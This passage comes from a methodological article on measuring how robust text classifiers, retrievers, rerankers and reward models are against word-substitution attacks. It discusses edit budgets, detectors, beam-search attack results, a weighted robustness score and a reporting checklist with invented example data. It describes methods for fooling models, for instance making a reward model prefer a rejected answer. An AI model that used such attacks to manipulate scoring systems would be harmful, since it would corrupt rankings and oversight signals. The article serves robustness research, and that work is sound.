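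Software might detect word substitutions that readers miss. Tuck and Verma built a detector that hides a text's most influential words one at a time and measures how far the vector representing the text moves each time. On average, the vectors of altered texts moved almost twice as far as those of unaltered texts. The detector classified texts as altered or unaltered with 86% to 92% accuracy for TextFooler and 76% to 87% for BERT-Attack, depending on the dataset and the target classifier.

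Such a detector could still be hard to use. Suppose it catches 90% of altered texts and wrongly flags 10% of unaltered ones. If one text in 1,000 is altered, fewer than 1% of flagged texts will be attacks. The detector can also do much worse on an unfamiliar attack. When trained on typos from DeepWordBug, it had an F1 score (which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.94 on the same attack and 0.65 on BERT-Attack. Setting a budget based on the risk of detection would require detection rates for different edit counts, at a false-alarm rate the operator could tolerate.

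In the study by Mozes and colleagues, crowdworkers used an average of 10.9 queries when they fooled the classifier without changing a review's sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler. That count excludes the queries needed to highlight the influential words, and an outside attacker might not have this help. The workers took an average of 111 minutes over four reviews, with wide variation. A query limit of 100 would hardly restrict someone working like this, although attacking thousands of reviews by hand would be impractical.

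To set a realistic budget, a researcher first has to describe the attacker. Someone trying to get one message past a filter may be able to rewrite most of it, while someone tampering with another person's published review may have to leave it looking almost unchanged.

### Telling models apart

A budget can be too small or too large to show a difference between models. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) examined this with models that score texts instead of assigning class labels. Retrievers and rerankers score passages for search engines, and reward models score chatbot answers. An attack succeeds if it makes a search model rank an irrelevant passage first or a reward model score a rejected answer above the preferred one.

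The attacks used beam search for up to 512 steps. At each step, the search kept 16 texts and tried 16 altered versions of each, so a full run could score about 131,000 versions of a single text. One test compared this search with a smaller one. The test used character edits and deleted, duplicated or swapped words to attack an ordinary retriever and one that the researchers had trained to resist such edits.

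| Retriever | Success, up to 128 steps, 8 texts with 8 versions each | Success, up to 512 steps, 16 texts with 16 versions each |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Trained against these edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

When attacked with the smaller search, the specially trained retriever seemed highly robust. With the larger search, it was still harder to attack than the ordinary retriever, but the attack succeeded on more than three-quarters of the passages. Tamber and colleagues conclude that small attack budgets can give a false sense of security.

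That conclusion is sound for the search as a whole, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the edit limit, because the larger search had more steps and also kept more texts and tried more versions of each. The researchers could separate these effects by counting how many of the larger search's attacks had succeeded by step 128. A high count would mean that the wider search made most of the difference, and a low count would mean that the extra steps did.

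Very large budgets can also hide differences, because almost every attack succeeds. The next table shows attacks that used a masked language model to replace words. The "combined" models were trained against several types of attack at once.

| Model type | Success, ordinary | Success, combined | Average steps, ordinary | Average steps, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% | 100% | 34 | 44 |
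| Reranker | 93.8% | 92.4% | 88 | 116 |
| Reward model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

The success rates differ by less than three percentage points, but the average number of steps rises by about 30% for the retriever and the reranker and 71% for the reward model. Failed attacks count as 512 steps, so this is a version of the capped mean described earlier. (A table caption in the paper calls it the average for successful attacks, which conflicts with the description of the method.)

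The number of steps can exceed the number of changed words, because the search can change the same word repeatedly. In one example, the attacker could edit only the second half of a passage about trees, which has 50 words. After 113 replacements, the passage ranked first for a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic. By then it included the words "rats rapidly begin craving coffee", so it was no longer entirely unrelated to the query. A limit of 512 steps may suit this kind of stress test, but it would make little sense as a word budget for an attack that has to preserve a review's meaning.

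Berger and colleagues object to strict constraints for a similar reason, although they were comparing search methods rather than models. A larger edit budget wouldn't have helped much in their constrained test, because most words had no permitted replacement. Before raising a budget, researchers should check whether the budget is what stops the attacks.

If a researcher chooses the budget at which two models differ most, the result will exaggerate the difference, because some gaps will be large by chance. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the budget on separate texts or by comparing the models over the whole range of budgets.

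### One score for several budgets

Chen and colleagues propose testing a model at several levels of change and combining the results. They give more weight to small changes because these are more likely to preserve the meaning. Let θ₁ be the model's accuracy at the highest level of change and θₙ its accuracy at the lowest. The score starts at V₁ = θ₁, and each further level updates it:

Vₜ = β × Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × θₜ

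With β = 0.5, the result at the lowest perturbation level counts for half of the final score, the next lowest for a quarter, and so on. In one test with typos, RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 was 66.3% when the attacker could change 5% of the characters, 45.0% at 10% and 5.8% at 60%. The final score was 49.8.

This makes good use of tests at several budgets, but a single score can hide important differences. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 70% at the lowest budget and 30% at the next, while another has 60% and 50%. If they do equally well at all the other budgets, they get the same score, but an operator worried about slightly larger changes would prefer the second model.

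The score also depends on which levels the researcher tests. If the lowest level is 5%, adding a test at 2% gives the 2% result half the weight and cuts the weight of the 5% result from half to a quarter. Two scores are comparable only if they use the same levels and β. The paper recommends a smaller β to put more emphasis on heavily altered texts, but in the formula a smaller β reduces that emphasis.

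Using the same weights for every type of change doesn't fit the human judgements well. Inflections remained acceptable even at 80%, so giving those results little weight discards useful evidence. For synonyms, half of the score would come from the 5% level, where annotators rejected most of the successful attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest using human validity ratings as weights in future work, which would address this problem. Readers would still need the separate results to see where a model starts to fail.

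### What to report

A report on a word substitution attack should include the following, whichever budget the researcher chooses.

1. **The full success curve, in words and in percentages.** As the example with ten reviews showed, switching between the two can reverse which texts look more vulnerable. The report should also say how it rounds percentage budgets.

2. **Results for separate length bands.** A combined curve depends on how many short and long texts are in the test set. Each band needs its own number of texts and median length. If the classifier cuts off long inputs, the report should give the cut-off and count only the words that the classifier reads.

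3. **All failed attacks.** Leaving them out makes an attack look stronger than it is. The report should count attacks that reached a query or time limit separately, and summarise edit counts with a median or capped mean that includes failures.

4. **The candidate set, search order and stopping rule.** Readers can't interpret an edit count without these, because each one affects how many words an attack changes.

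5. **The query limit and how many attacks reached it.** The count shows whether the query limit, and not the edit budget, stopped the attacks.

6. **A stronger search on a random subsample.** This gives an idea of how many failures are due to the search and not to a robust classifier. It helps to try more than one method. In Chen and colleagues' typo test at the 5% level, RoBERTa's accuracy was 66.3% when the attack targeted influential words but 35.5% when it placed typos at random and tried at least 100 versions of each text. Certificates can add a lower bound on robustness if they cover the same replacements.

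7. **A human check at the main budget.** Raters should see altered texts from every length band, mixed with unaltered ones. The unaltered texts show how often people disagree with the original label even without an attack. Separate questions about the label and the meaning would catch changes that preserve a review's sentiment but alter its details.

In this example with invented data, a researcher wants to know how often an attack can flip a classifier's predictions on film reviews without changing the sentiment a reader sees in them.

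| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Texts | 320 reviews; the classifier labelled 300 correctly, 100 in each length band |
| Candidates | up to ten neighbours per word from a word embedding, with the same part of speech |
| Search | left to right, stopping at the first wrong label |
| Query limit | ten per word plus one for the original, enough for a full pass; no attack ran out |
| Main budget | 10% of the words, rounded down, chosen before the test |
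| Accuracy under attack at 10% | 44% of all 320 reviews |
| Stronger search | full greedy flipped 22 of 30 randomly chosen reviews at 10%; left-to-right flipped 16 of the same 30 |
| Human check | five raters, majority vote, on 60 reviews flipped within 10% and 60 unaltered reviews |

The researcher would plot the full curves. This table gives selected points, using the 100 attacked reviews in each band as the denominator.

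| | 10–50 words | 51–150 words | 151–400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 25 | 100 | 240 |
| Flipped within 1 word | 18% | 6% | 2% |
| Flipped within 5 words | 52% | 35% | 18% |
| Flipped within 20 words | 62% | 70% | 68% |
| Flipped within 5% of words | 14% | 34% | 47% |
| Flipped within 10% of words | 31% | 56% | 72% |
| Flipped within 20% of words | 51% | 70% | 84% |
| Never flipped | 37% | 26% | 13% |
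| Median edit count, failures included | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Altered reviews that kept their label for raters | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Unaltered reviews that raters labelled correctly | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Short reviews look the most vulnerable with a budget of five words, but long reviews do with a budget of 10%. In the subsample of 30 reviews, full greedy search flipped six more than left-to-right search with the same budget, which suggests that left-to-right search misses many possible attacks.

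The human check also lowers the estimates. Multiplying each success rate at the 10% budget by the share of altered reviews that kept their label reduces it from 31% to about 19% for short reviews, from 56% to about 42% for medium ones and from 72% to about 61% for long ones. The adjusted rates are rough because each band had only 20 altered reviews, but they are closer to what the researcher wanted to know.
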